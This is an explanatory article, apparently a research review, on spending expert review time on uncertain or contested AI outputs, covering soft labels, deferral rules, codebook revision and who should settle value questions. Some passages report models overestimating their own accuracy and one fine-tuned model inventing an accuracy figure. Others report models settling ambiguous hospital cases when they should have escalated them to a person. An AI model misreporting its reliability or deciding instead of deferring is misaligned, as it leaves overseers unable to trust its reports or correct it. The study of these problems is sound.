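The paper recommends training and evaluating with measures that compare whole distributions of labels, such as Kullback-Leibler divergence. It cites a 2019 study in which image classifiers trained on soft labels performed better on data unlike their training set. It also recommends letting selection rules choose items that already have a label, so that they can be labeled again, which ordinary rules never allow. One method, taken from earlier work, predicts how much annotators will disagree on each item and picks the items where this differs most from the model's own entropy. The poem would score zero, since both entropies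 are 1 bit. The proof step would score 1 bit, because the model's entropy is 1 bit and the mathematicians' is zero.

The same rule would flag a pair of poems on which poets are evenly split but the reward model is 95% sure. The difference in entropy is 0.71 bits, and collecting several labels would correct the model's overconfidence. However, the rule depends on an accurate forecast of disagreement, and for chat responses such forecasts are still little better than guessing.

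The paper also recommends choosing who labels an item as well as which item to label, since the answer may depend on the judge. It also points to labels that record the uncertainty in the share of judges who approve an answer. If three of four judges approve, the share is 75%, but with no other information the true rate could easily be 50% or 90%. If 75 of 100 approve, the true rate is almost certainly between 65% and 85%. Storing only "75%" instead of the individual votes loses this difference.

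None of these sources compares removal, single labels and soft labels on AI outputs that experts have judged. The arithmetic and the experiments still suggest a different treatment for each kind of item:

| Kind of item | Treatment in training data |
|---|---|
| A clear answer with a careless or unqualified label | Correct the label and keep the item |
| An underspecified prompt | State the intended reading and label again, or remove |
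| A near-tie under a shared standard | Keep; one label per item is enough |
| Opposed tastes | Keep every vote, linked to the judge, and train on the shares |
| Opposed values | Leave out until the policy owner has set a rule |
| A skill the model cannot learn | Leave out for now; check again with a new model |

Items that experts disagree on because their values differ need separate treatment, since even a soft label sets a policy. If physicians split evenly on whether to give a prognosis bluntly or gently, training on the vote shares teaches the reward model to score both styles equally, and the assistant's style then depends on whatever other features the reward model scores highly.

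A developer can test these treatments by training one reward model with each and comparing them on held-out outputs that several experts have judged. The test set must include the ambiguous outputs, because without them a model that is overconfident about them will look as good as one that isn't. It must also record every expert's verdict. With only one verdict per output, no model can average more than 50% accuracy on evenly split pairs, and accuracy can't distinguish a model that predicts 50% from one that predicts 95%.

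## Whether contested outputs deserve expert time

Physicians may read the same chart, judge a drafted answer separately, discuss it, and still disagree about how bluntly an assistant should tell a patient how long they are likely to live. Once a panel has shown that the disagreement is genuine, the developer has to decide whether the output deserves more expert time.

### The case against

The simplest objection is that another verdict changes little. Suppose ten physicians have judged the blunt answer and split five to five. An eleventh verdict moves the share of approvals to about 55% or 45%, and the developer is no closer to a decision.

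An expert's training also gives them no special right to decide a contested question. An oncologist knows how long patients with a given tumour usually live, but medical training doesn't settle whether candour matters more than comfort. Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026), in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, argue that fixing the meaning of a contested term is an exercise of power. Courts and legislatures can do it because identifiable people there have to justify their reading, and others can challenge it. The paper criticises language models that settle such terms on their own, but the objection applies just as well to a contract physician whose anonymous click becomes a training label, since no patient can find out who decided or ask why.

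Repeated verdicts on one question also take expert time away from the rest of the queue. At three minutes each, twenty verdicts on the prognosis question take an hour, which experts could have spent on twenty drug answers the model can't yet judge.

### The case for

The outputs that divide experts are often ones that can do real harm, such as answers about end-of-life care or the line between political speech and threats. A rule that selects outputs only by how much the model would learn from a label does not account for this potential harm.

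A response to a contested question can also contain errors that nobody disputes. For example, a blunt answer may quote a survival figure for the wrong stage of the disease, and physicians who disagree about its tone would all reject the figure. Zhang and colleagues found mistakes in some of the response pairs that annotators disagreed on.

Finally, somebody has to set the policy, because the assistant will keep getting the prognosis question and will answer it in some way even if the developer drops the output from training.

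People on both sides tend to assume that an expert reviewing a contested output only approves or rejects it. If review is limited to that, the case against it is stronger, because the expert can't correct a survival figure or write a rule. The arguments in favour are therefore reasons to ask experts for such things as corrections or rules instead.

### What happens when nobody decides

Hospitals in Minnesota have to report 29 kinds of adverse event under state policy, and safety staff read incident reports to decide which ones qualify. Han, Young and colleagues (2026) turned this policy into a test for language models in *PSEBench*. They broke each clause into the conditions that make an event reportable, checked the result by hand, and had a language model write realistic incident reports to match. In 257 of the 5,074 cases, the report contains every relevant fact but the policy gives no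 answer or contradicts itself. The right answer in these cases is "uncertain", which every model could choose and which sends the case to a person.

The table shows five of the 15 models. A complete case is one where the facts and the policy together give a clear answer.

| Model | Complete cases judged correctly | Ambiguous cases marked "uncertain" | Ambiguous cases marked "reportable" |
|---|---|---|---|
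| GPT-5.5 | 97.8% | 66.5% | 32.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98.6% | 65.4% | 23.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 95.8% | 56.8% | 40.1% |
| GPT-5 | 97.0% | 7.8% | 72.4% |
| MedGemma (27 billion parameters) | 60.3% | 0.0% | 98.4% |

Twelve of the 15 models escalated fewer than half of the ambiguous cases and called most of the rest reportable. GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 were less than a point apart on complete cases, so ordinary accuracy would not have revealed the difference in how often they escalated. The jump in escalation from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 suggests that later models may escalate more often.

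Reporting a doubtful event is arguably safer than not reporting it, though Han and colleagues point out that frequent false alarms would overwhelm safety managers. The cases are synthetic, and two patient safety experts agreed that all 30 sampled cases meant to be ambiguous were ambiguous. However, they reviewed the cases together, which is weaker evidence than two separate opinions.

All 257 ambiguous cases in the test come from 11 gaps in the policy, each of which the pipeline wrote up as about 23 different incidents. Experts reviewing the cases one at a time would have to give 257 verdicts, some of which would probably conflict. Whoever is responsible for the policy would settle the whole set by ruling on the 11 gaps.

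Gur-Arieh and colleagues call it ambiguity collapse when a model picks one of a term's several legitimate readings, bypassing the debate people would normally have about it. One of their examples is an Iowa school district that had to remove library books depicting "sex acts" and used ChatGPT to screen its catalogue. The Bible is a borderline case under that rule, but a yes or no from the model doesn't show that. If the answer then goes into a dataset as a label, the model's reading becomes the default and is harder to reopen. More consistent models wouldn't solve the problem, because when they all agree, the chosen reading looks like the only one.

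The paper gives examples of these costs but does not measure them, and it accepts that a model often has to pick one reading to be useful. Still, a review form that offers only "approve" and "reject" also reduces several readings to one, except that a physician makes the choice instead of the model.

### What an expert can produce besides a vote

A panel can decide one case, give its reasons, and have reviewers apply the ruling to similar cases. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe how courts avoid settling too much at once. Some judges decide only the dispute in front of them, without settling the underlying theory, and courts can postpone a question while the wider debate is still developing. Similarly, a ruling on prognosis could allow the assistant to give a survival estimate to an adult patient who asks for one directly, and leave open what it should tell relatives. A reviewer with a new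 case would then ask whether it is more like an example the panel allowed or one it prohibited. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest this comparison as an alternative to applying an abstract definition.

Rulings can also damage cooperation between people with different views, which sometimes depends on a term being vague. A hospital's staff may all support "compassionate honesty" until a ruling shows that they meant different things by it. A developer may therefore have a good reason to leave some questions without a ruling, provided the assistant doesn't quietly settle them instead.

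Experts can also check whether a response that presents several views describes each as its holders would, gives accurate evidence, and includes every serious position, without judging which view is right. Experts who disagree about the question can often agree on these points. The HealthBench physicians, for example, disagreed no more often over prompts about unsettled medicine than over ordinary ones.

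A developer may also want a record of the range of opinion, for instance before writing a policy. The judges' reasons then matter more than how many hold each view, because an even split among 20 judges has a margin of error of about 22 percentage points. To collect them, the panel only has to be large enough to include the less common views. If 20% of physicians hold a view, a panel of five has a 67% chance of including at least one of them, and a panel of ten has an 89% chance.

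### Rewriting the rules that annotators follow

Many disagreements come from gaps in the instructions, and an expert can fix the instructions instead of the labels. He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*, tested this on a codebook, the document that defines each label and the rules for applying it. Their project sorted what mathematics tutors say to students into 30 categories. Two education experts wrote the first codebook in January 2026, then spent six months labelling transcripts, discussing their differences and revising the codebook.

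The researchers took the January version and looked for a faster way to improve it:

1. Six language models from different companies used the January codebook to label 6,595 tutor remarks that the experts had not seen.
2. For each remark, the researchers measured how much the models disagreed, as the entropy of their votes divided by its maximum. A three-to-three split scores 0.39, and six different labels score 1.
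3. The experts gave input based on the remarks that divided the models, in one of three forms. They edited changes that a language model had proposed, answered written questions about where a label begins and ends, or labelled the remarks themselves and explained why.
4. A language model used this input to revise the codebook.
5. The six models labelled 4,032 other remarks with each version, and the researchers compared the results with the labels the two experts had agreed on.

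| Codebook | Time per expert | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| January version | none added | 53.4% |
| Revised by a language model alone | none added | 53.1% |
| Experts edited proposed changes | 0.9 hours | 52.0–53.7% |
| Experts answered questions | 3.0 hours | 55.2–60.5% |
| Experts labelled hard cases and gave reasons | 2.8 hours | 64.9% |
| Experts' own version after six months | about 300 hours on the whole project | 57.8% |

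The ranges cover different ways of turning the experts' input into a codebook. Having experts check proposed edits was close to useless, probably because the language model that wrote the edits had to guess which side of each boundary the experts would choose. When experts label a real case, they have to choose a side, and the model can generalise from the reason they give.

Turning the 120 judgments from this method into rules raised the number of correct labels in the test set by about 460, whereas using them as ordinary labels would have settled 120 remarks. The gain was largest for the ten labels on which the models had disagreed most. The F1 score for these rose from 0.295 to 0.568, compared with 0.429 for the six-month codebook.

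The comparison favours the fast method. Both experts had already finished the six months of work, so their three hours drew on what they had learned from it, and a newcomer might do much worse. They also used the three forms of input in the same order, with labelling last, after two rounds of practice. The six-month codebook was written for people to read, whereas a language model wrote the other codebooks for language models. The comparison also covers only one project with two experts, as He and colleagues acknowledge.

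The study is also more about unclear rules than opposed values, because the two experts reached agreement on the test labels. Each hard case went to only one of them. If a developer did this with the prognosis question, every model would apply one physician's view as a rule, which is the same problem as the anonymous click on a larger scale. Two experts should therefore judge each case separately, and if their reasons conflict, the case should go to the policy owner before anyone writes it into the codebook.

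The question-and-answer method may suit contested matters better than its accuracy suggests. Both experts scored it 7 out of 7 for mental effort, but also 7 for raising distinctions they had not considered before, compared with 5.5 for labelling with reasons. Such questions would probably help a panel work out what it disagrees about.

### Adding context or talking it over

A developer who wants to improve the instructions still has to know whether judges disagree or are just unsure. Chen and Zhang (2023), in *Judgment Sieve*, measure the two separately by asking each judge for a range of acceptable ratings instead of a single number. Ambiguity is the average width of the ranges. Agreement between two judges depends on how much their ranges overlap, compared with what chance would give. If judge $i$ accepts ratings from $l_i$ to $u_i$ on a scale from 0 to 1, then judge $i$'s agreement with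 judge $j$ is

$$\frac{\text{overlap of the two ranges}}{u_i - l_i} - (u_j - l_j)$$

Suppose two physicians each give a range for how acceptable the blunt answer is. If one gives 0.1 to 0.3 and the other 0.7 to 0.9, the average width is 0.2 and the agreement is −0.2, so both are sure but they disagree. If both give 0.2 to 0.8, the width is 0.6 and the agreement is 0.4. They share the same doubt, and the patient's chart might resolve it.

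The *Judgment Sieve* workflow adds context to items with high ambiguity. Items with high disagreement go to a small group, which discusses them and then writes a guideline for similar cases. Chen and Zhang tried this with crowdworkers, who rated 50 word pairs for similarity and 50 online comments for toxicity. New workers then rated the items with the added context or the new guidelines.

Each remedy worked on the items it was meant for. Context reduced ambiguity by 21.4% for the most ambiguous tenth of the word pairs and by 25.7% for the most ambiguous tenth of the comments. The guidelines reduced disagreement by 22.2% for the most disputed tenth of the word pairs and by 11.2% for the most disputed tenth of the comments. Each tenth is only five items, and items picked for extreme scores tend to score lower when measured again, even without a remedy. Applying the other remedy to the same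 items is a partial check on this, because it did not lower their scores significantly.

The smaller effect on toxicity would make sense if people disagree about it partly because of their values. Giving context to every item lowered ambiguity but seemed to raise disagreement slightly, by 2.06% for the word pairs and 3.54% for the comments, though neither increase was significant at the researchers' threshold. People who see the whole exchange may realise that they differ about what counts as toxic. When the researchers simulated giving each item only the remedy it needed, both kinds of uncertainty fell on average across the dataset, but not by a statistically significant amount.

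The guidelines were often narrow. For example, the rule that statements about policies, as opposed to people, are not toxic helps with few other comments. Chen and Zhang warn that instructions can grow until nobody can find the relevant rule, and suggest reasoning from past decisions instead, as courts do.

### Sorting cases by the reasons behind them

Written reasons might show which disagreements are about values before any expert sees the output. Two judges who mention the same considerations but reach opposite verdicts probably weigh them differently, while judges who mention different ones may have read the output differently. In *Knowing When to Escalate*, Wawer and Chudziak (2026) used this idea to build a selection method for content moderation. They prompted one language model to act as five moderators, each focused on one of harm, context, community norms, free expression and the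 law. Each moderator decided whether to keep or remove a comment and explained why. The method measured how similar the five explanations were and whether at least four of the verdicts matched.

The test used 1,000 comments from a hate-speech dataset that records each annotator's label. The last column gives the average disagreement among the human annotators, from 0 to 1.

| The model's reasons | The model's verdicts | Comments | Human disagreement |
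|---|---|---|---|
| Different | Same | 197 | 0.34 |
| Similar | Same | 41 | 0.59 |
| Different | Divided | 635 | 0.73 |
| Similar | Divided | 127 | 0.81 |

People disagreed most about the comments where the simulated moderators gave similar reasons for opposite verdicts, as the idea predicts. But most of the difference in the table comes from whether the verdicts were divided. The paper also treats comments with similar reasons and matching verdicts as candidates for automatic decisions, yet people disagreed about these much more than about comments with different reasons and matching verdicts. Only 41 comments had similar reasons and matching verdicts, so this may be chance.

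The method identified the quarter of comments that divided people most with an AUROC of 0.72, compared with 0.66 for counting the five verdicts alone and 0.73 for a classifier trained on human disagreement. Its advantage over counting verdicts disappeared when all five simulated moderators had the same prompt, so the advantage depends on choosing viewpoints that matter for the task. The test used a single collection of English comments and no professional moderators.

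The method also doesn't establish why people disagree. One comment accused "these people" of destroying what others had built. The moderators focused on harm and community norms voted to remove it, and those focused on free expression and the law voted to keep it. A sentence of context might have settled this apparent conflict of values, because nobody could tell from the comment who "these people" were. Wawer and Chudziak note that the explanations may also be rationalisations the model produced after reaching its verdict.

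The score can help decide which outputs to review first, but the reasons experts write are a better guide to what to do next. If two physicians rely on different facts, each should see the other's facts and judge again. If they rely on the same facts and still disagree, a third physician is unlikely to help, and the question should go to whoever sets the policy. None of these studies tested this procedure.

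### Who should settle a question of values

If experts have no special authority over values, someone else has to decide, and each candidate has a weakness. People directly affected by the answer know things that specialists don't. For example, a patient who has heard a prognosis can say which words helped. Gur-Arieh and colleagues add that excluding people from such decisions is an injustice in itself, and that people who expect to be dismissed stop offering their views. But patients disagree too, and those well enough to sit on a panel may not represent the rest.

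When an assistant serves everyone, the general public has a better claim to settle contested questions, but a majority can easily decide a question whose harms fall on a few people. If one person in 200 has a terminal illness, a random panel of 100 will include no terminally ill people about 61% of the time. A public panel on prognosis would therefore need to recruit patients deliberately, or at least hear from them before it votes.

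The policy owner can act on the decision, revise it and answer for its effects. But the owner usually works for the company that sells the assistant and has an interest in avoiding complaints. Gur-Arieh and colleagues find safeguards in law that language models lack, and these would help here. The owner should sign the rule, publish the reasons for it, and give users a way to challenge it.

For the prognosis question, physicians can establish what the survival figures mean and how reliable they are for one person. Patients can explain what they wanted to know and when, and the policy owner can use both accounts to write the rule. These roles sometimes overlap, because a physician who calls a dose "prudent" is judging both the size of a risk and how much risk is acceptable. If physicians estimate the chance of a serious side effect and then separately judge whether that chance is worth taking,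 the policy owner can see which judgment they disagree about.

Some questions don't need a general rule, because the answer affects only the person who asks. The assistant can ask a patient how much detail they want before it gives any figures, and physicians who disagree about how blunt to be might all accept that. Asking the user doesn't work when the answer affects other people, as when moderators may remove a comment or a hospital has a duty to report an injury. In the Minnesota cases, a hospital's safety expert can recognise that the policy has a gap, but only the authority responsible for the policy can fill it.

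## A worked selection run with a fixed expert budget

A developer has 1,000 uncertain outputs and enough expert time to review 300 of them. To choose the 300, the developer needs a rule for valuing each review and a procedure for applying it without using most of the expert time on checks.

### What one review is worth

A review is worth an expert's time if it is likely to change what happens to the output, if other experts would give the same verdict, and if the change matters. For one output,

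$$\text{value per minute} = \frac{P(\text{review changes the decision}) \times P(\text{experts agree}) \times \text{benefit}}{\text{minutes}}$$

The second factor should exclude chance agreement, so a developer can use a double-labelled pilot to calculate Cohen's kappa for each group of similar outputs. A group of poems that divides poets evenly gets a kappa of 0, and the earlier group with 80% agreement gets 0.6.

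The table applies the rule to four outputs, with invented figures and benefits in arbitrary points.

| Output | Chance that review changes the decision | Agreement beyond luck | Benefit | Minutes | Value per minute | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug answer | 30% | 0.80 | 60 | 10 | 1.44 | 0.88 |
| Proof step | 50% | 0.95 | 10 | 15 | 0.32 | 1 |
| Clumsy sentence | 40% | 0.60 | 1 | 1 | 0.24 | 0.97 |
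| Poem | 50% | 0 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

Ranking by entropy puts the drug answer last and the poem tied for first. The benefit of a review depends on its purpose. A label used to train the model helps with every similar output, so reviewing a common type of proof step could be worth far more than 10 points.

For an AI agent that works through many steps, the first factor also depends on timing. In their survey *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) argue that the probability of failure matters less than whether stepping in now would change the outcome. For example, reviewing a deletion after the agent has carried it out can't bring the files back.

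### Why deferral should not follow uncertainty alone

Deferral means handing a decision from the model to a person. Okati, De and Gomez-Rodriguez (2021), in *Differentiable Learning Under Triage*, prove which cases a model should defer when people can take only a fixed share of them. The best rule defers case $x$ when

$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(m(x), y)] - \mathbb{E}[\ell(h, y)] > t$$

Here $m(x)$ is the model's answer, $h$ is an expert's answer, $y$ is the right answer, and $\ell$ is the loss from a wrong one. The budget determines the threshold $t$. The model's uncertainty affects only the first term. On the poem, the model and the expert each have a 50% chance of disagreeing with the next qualified judge, so the difference is zero. On the proof step, a mathematician who errs 5% of the time lowers the expected loss by 0.45. For a drug answer with a 20% risk of error, physicians who err 2% of the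 time lower the expected loss by 0.18, so it should go to an expert before the poem.

The calculation has to account for expert disagreement in each case. Suppose half of all physicians estimate that a patient will live 6 months, the other half say 18, and the patient lives 12. The average estimate is exactly right, so a developer who uses it would count the expert's loss as zero, even though the one physician the developer gets will be six months off. Okati and colleagues prove that replacing individual experts with their average biases the estimated loss whenever experts disagree.

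Their analysis also separates deferral from active learning. In active learning, the model learns from expert labels and then has to do well on every later output. A model that defers has to do well only on the outputs it keeps, so a model trained to handle everything is often not the best one to pair with experts.

Deferral can also free time for second opinions. *The Algorithmic Automation Problem* (Raghu, Blumer and colleagues, 2019) ranked photographs of the back of the eye by estimated human error minus estimated algorithm error. The doctors' error rate was roughly 5.5% and the algorithm's was 4%. Dividing the photographs between them lowered the error rate to roughly 3.5%. The algorithm made no errors on about 40% of the photographs, so doctors could spend their time on the others. If the algorithm takes half of the photographs, a budget of one doctor per photograph allows two doctors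 for each of the rest. Ranking by the algorithm's uncertainty alone also beat full automation, but by less than ranking with separate predictions of the two error rates.

*Calibrate-Then-Delegate* (2026) compared two ways of choosing which cases a weaker safety monitor should hand to a stronger one. At the same budget, choosing by the predicted value of the handover beat choosing by uncertainty by 3.8 AUROC points and 2.8 points of accuracy. Choosing by uncertainty led to handovers that replaced a correct verdict with a wrong one, and it missed cases where the weaker monitor was confidently wrong. The stronger monitor was itself a model, so the result may not carry over to human experts, who disagree with each other more.

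### Setting the threshold from costs

Many developers will start from a simpler rule. If a wrong answer costs $c_w$ and a review costs $c_\ell$, a model that is right with probability $p$ should escalate when

$$p < 1 - \frac{c_\ell}{c_w}$$

If an error costs four times as much as a review, a model should escalate when its chance of being correct is below 75%. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) tested whether language models behave this way. Eight models predicted human decisions, such as whether a lender would approve a loan, and then chose to act on the prediction or escalate. Each prompt included the accuracy of a simple statistical rule in similar cases. The accuracy at which a model escalated half the time ranged from 53% for GPT-5-mini to over 100% for two others, and differed widely even between models from the same company. The models overestimated their own accuracy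 in 66% of the conditions.

Stating the cost ratio and allowing more reasoning raised GPT-5-mini's share of cost-optimal decisions from 64.7% to 87.1%. Fine-tuning a small Qwen model on worked calculations raised its share to almost 100%. But when the prompt left out the accuracy figure, the Qwen model's output included a made-up one, and at a cost ratio of four its decisions were correct only 48% to 68% of the time. A developer would do better to estimate $p$ from held-out expert labels and apply the threshold in ordinary code.

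The rule also takes the human's answer as the truth, so it sends every contested output to an expert. Subtracting the expert's own error rate $e$, as the result of Okati and colleagues implies, gives

$$p < 1 - \frac{c_\ell}{c_w} - e$$

If an error costs four times as much as a review, the threshold for the proof step is 70%. The model's 50% is below that, so the step qualifies for review. For the poem, where $e$ is 50%, the threshold is only 25%, so the poem does not qualify.

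Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Performance Predictors*, estimated both costs in money for content moderation. They multiplied review time by the reviewers' hourly rate and estimated the business lost through missed errors. A review cost about 0.64 times as much as an error, which would justify escalation only when the model is less than 36% likely to be right. However, their cost formula charges for missed errors and also credits the same amount for caught ones. This counts each error twice and raises the threshold to 68%, so developers who copy the formula will buy too many reviews.

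A third option is to withhold the output or ask the user what they want. Peale, Devic and colleagues (2026), in *Flexible Routing via Uncertainty Decomposition*, assign a loss to all three. Using the model's prediction incurs its full expected loss. Asking an expert incurs the part of that loss that no one can remove, plus a penalty $\alpha$. Withholding incurs a fixed loss $\beta$. The table uses squared error, with invented values of 0.05 for $\alpha$ and 0.20 for $\beta$.

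| Output | Use the prediction | Ask an expert | Withhold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poem, correctly predicted at 50% | 0.25 | 0.30 | **0.20** |
| Invalid proof step, predicted at 50% | 0.25 | **0.05** | 0.20 |
| Routine answer, correctly predicted at 90% | **0.09** | 0.14 | 0.20 |

Peale and colleagues estimate the two parts of the loss from repeated labels, so a developer can change the fees without retraining. They assume the expert supplies the true distribution of verdicts. A single poet doesn't supply that distribution, and taking one poet's verdict as the answer would raise the poem's loss from 0.25 to 0.50 before adding the fee.

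### An invented run

The following example is invented. A developer has a pool of 1,000 outputs, all with high entropy, and a budget of 300 reviews. Experts could settle 350 of the outputs, and the other 650 are ambiguous, but the developer doesn't know which are which. Every review takes the same time and has the same benefit, so the aim is to spend reviews on outputs that experts can settle. The run has six steps:

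1. **Pilot.** Two experts separately judge 60 outputs drawn at random.
2. **Score.** The developer computes a mutual-information score and a forecast of human disagreement for each output, and checks the prompts for missing details.
3. **Sort by cause.** These results divide the pool into outputs the model hasn't learned to judge, unclear prompts, matters of taste and matters of policy.
4. **Send.** Experts get the first group. Each of the others goes to whoever can settle it, such as the user or the policy owner, or stays out of the run.
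5. **Audit.** Experts check a random sample of the outputs that the filter kept from them.
6. **Revise.** The developer retrains the ensemble on the new labels, moves the thresholds and starts the next batch.

Suppose the scoring and sorting steps keep 80% of the outputs that experts could settle and 30% of the ambiguous ones. That leaves 280 outputs that experts could settle and 195 ambiguous ones, or 475 in all. A label counts as useful here if it is for an output that experts could settle.

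| Method | How the 300 reviews are spent | Useful labels |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 300 on the pool | 105 |
| Filter, no pilot | 300 on the 475 that pass | 177 |
| Pilot, then filter | 120 on the pilot, 180 on outputs that pass | 127 |

Selecting by entropy does no better than selecting at random, because every output in the pool has high entropy. Either way, 35% of the reviews are useful, compared with 59% among outputs that pass the filter. The pilot uses 120 reviews to label 60 outputs, about 21 of which experts can settle. The remaining 180 reviews add 106 more that experts can settle.

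For a single batch, the pilot yields more useful labels than selecting by entropy alone only if the budget exceeds about 208 reviews. The pilot is worthwhile when the developer reuses the filter. Over four batches of 300 reviews, one pilot and the filter yield about 658 useful labels, compared with 420 for entropy alone.

Skipping the pilot looks better still, but the developer then has no evidence that the filter works. If the two rates were reversed, so that the filter kept 30% of the outputs that experts could settle and 80% of the ambiguous ones, it would yield only 50 useful labels. The pilot would probably reveal this. With the good filter, the two experts should agree on about 79% of the pilot outputs that pass and 57% of those that don't. The gap is about two standard errors, which is enough to suggest that the filter helps but not to measure how much.

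The assumed filter performance is also optimistic. Its two rates correspond to an AUROC of about 0.83, if the scores of the two groups follow normal curves of equal width. The best forecast of disagreement over chat responses reached 0.648. A filter with that AUROC, set to keep the same 80% of outputs that reflect model ignorance, would let through about 62% of the ambiguous outputs and yield 123 useful labels. With a pilot, the total would be about 95, fewer than selecting by entropy gives.

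When a filter is built on a score, sending experts the 300 top-scoring outputs yields more useful labels than sending a random 300 from those that pass. Under the same assumption, the top 300 yield about 212 useful labels with the strong filter and 148 with the weak one.

### Tests of routing by two scores

There is little evidence on how well real filters of this type work. Inoshita and Ueno (2026), in *Interpretable Uncertainty Routing Separating Emotion Ambiguity from Distribution Shift*, trained an ensemble of five image models to name the emotion on a face, using photographs with ten human votes each. Disagreement among the voters had a correlation of 0.657 with the aleatoric score, which is the members' average entropy, and 0.586 with the epistemic score, which is mutual information. The aleatoric correlation was higher, as expected, but the epistemic score, which should not depend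 on ambiguity, correlated with it almost as strongly.

They then mixed clean photographs with an equal number of corrupted ones, such as blurred or noisy images. The system was meant to reject the corrupted photographs and keep ambiguous faces, reporting them as ambiguous. With thresholds that rejected 70% of the corrupted photographs, the mutual-information score kept 18.0% of the ambiguous faces, and a single model's confidence kept 9.8%. Inoshita and Ueno correctly report this as a 1.8-fold improvement, but both scores did worse than rejecting 70% of all photographs at random, which would have kept 30% of the ambiguous faces. The ensemble disagreed more about ambiguous faces than about many of the corrupted photographs, probably because some of the corruption was mild.

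In the same experiments, a single model's confidence was the better choice when the only aim was to withhold likely errors. A method that saved compute by freezing the image model and varying only the final layer produced epistemic scores that did not change with corruption. Small heads on a frozen reward model save compute in a similar way, so a developer who uses them should first test their scores on deliberately unfamiliar outputs.

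*Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* seems to support spending human effort on ambiguous items instead. Its classifier first predicts simple facts about a text, called concepts, such as whether a restaurant's service was good, and then predicts the overall sentiment. Substituting recorded values for the predictions of the five concepts with the highest aleatoric scores raised accuracy by 18.9 points on average, compared with 4.3 points for the five with the highest epistemic scores.

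The averages cover only three runs on two datasets. The restaurant reviews have four concepts, so replacing five should have given the same result under either ranking, which makes that gap hard to interpret. The other dataset has no record of human disagreement, and a language model supplied its concept labels. Corrections in this test are also copied from the dataset's answers, which an expert reviewing an ambiguous item would not have.

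The paper also sorts restaurant reviews into four groups by whether each score is high or low:

| Epistemic score | Aleatoric score | Suggested action | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Trust the model | 78.8% |
| High | Low | Collect training data | 56.6% |
| Low | High | Send to human review | 85.7% |
| High | High | Abstain | 65.3% |

Human reviewers would get the group with the fewest errors, 14 in 100, while the group marked for training data has 43 in 100. This choice may suit someone who wants to record legitimate differences of opinion, but the second row is the one to send to experts for catching errors or teaching the model.

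Peale and colleagues found that their router gained little over simpler ones when the removable and irremovable parts of the loss rose and fell together. A developer can check for this before using any expert time by computing the rank correlation between the two scores across the pool. If it is close to 1, the second score adds almost no information, and the developer should sort by the type of output instead.

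### Auditing the dropped outputs

In the invented run, the filter drops 525 outputs, 70 of which experts could have settled. A random sample of 30 dropped outputs should therefore contain about four that experts could have settled. If the filter worked as assumed, a sample would contain eight or more only about 4% of the time. If the filter dropped half of the outputs that experts could settle, the sample would contain about eight on average. So finding eight or more is a good reason to loosen the threshold.

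Counting every output on which two experts agree would give too high a number, because they would also agree by chance on about 13 of the 26 ambiguous ones. It takes fewer judgments to have one expert judge all 30 and mark those with a definite error or a definite answer, giving the reason. A second expert then checks only the marked ones. If the first expert's 30 judgments come out of the budget of 300, the run ends with about 163 useful labels instead of 177.

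The audit doesn't show whether the selected labels improve the model, so the developer also needs a random comparison arm. Suppose 60 of the 300 reviews go to outputs drawn at random from the whole pool. About 21 of these will be useful, compared with about 35 of every 60 that the filter selects, so the total number of useful reviews falls to about 162. The developer then compares a model trained on the random labels with one trained on an equal number of selected labels. Sixty labels may be too few to change a large model noticeably, so the comparison should run over several batches.

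Neither check covers outputs that never entered the pool because the model was confident about them. If 5% of those are wrong, a random sample of 20 will contain no errors 36% of the time, and a sample of 60 about 5% of the time. Some of the budget should go to sampling these outputs, particularly where a mistake could hurt someone.

| Sign of failure | Likely cause | What to change |
|---|---|---|
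| Experts agree no more often on selected outputs than on random ones | The scores don't separate ignorance from ambiguity | Go back to random selection until they do |
| The audit finds many outputs that experts could have settled | The threshold is too strict | Keep more outputs |
| Experts keep asking what the user meant | The prompt check misses unclear requests | Give the check a list of details that matter |
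| Near-copies fill the batch | The scores ignore overlap | Score the batch as a whole |
| The model trained on selected labels does no better than the one trained on random labels | The labels teach the model nothing it needs | Select for the outputs that users will actually request |

A filter for hard but answerable outputs may select ones that take longer to review. In the invented run, the filter loses its whole advantage over entropy if the outputs that pass take about 1.7 times as long to review as the average output. The developer should therefore record review times and set the budget in minutes.

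The rates of 80% and 30% hold only for one model, one panel of experts and one mix of prompts. When any of these changes, the developer needs a new pilot.
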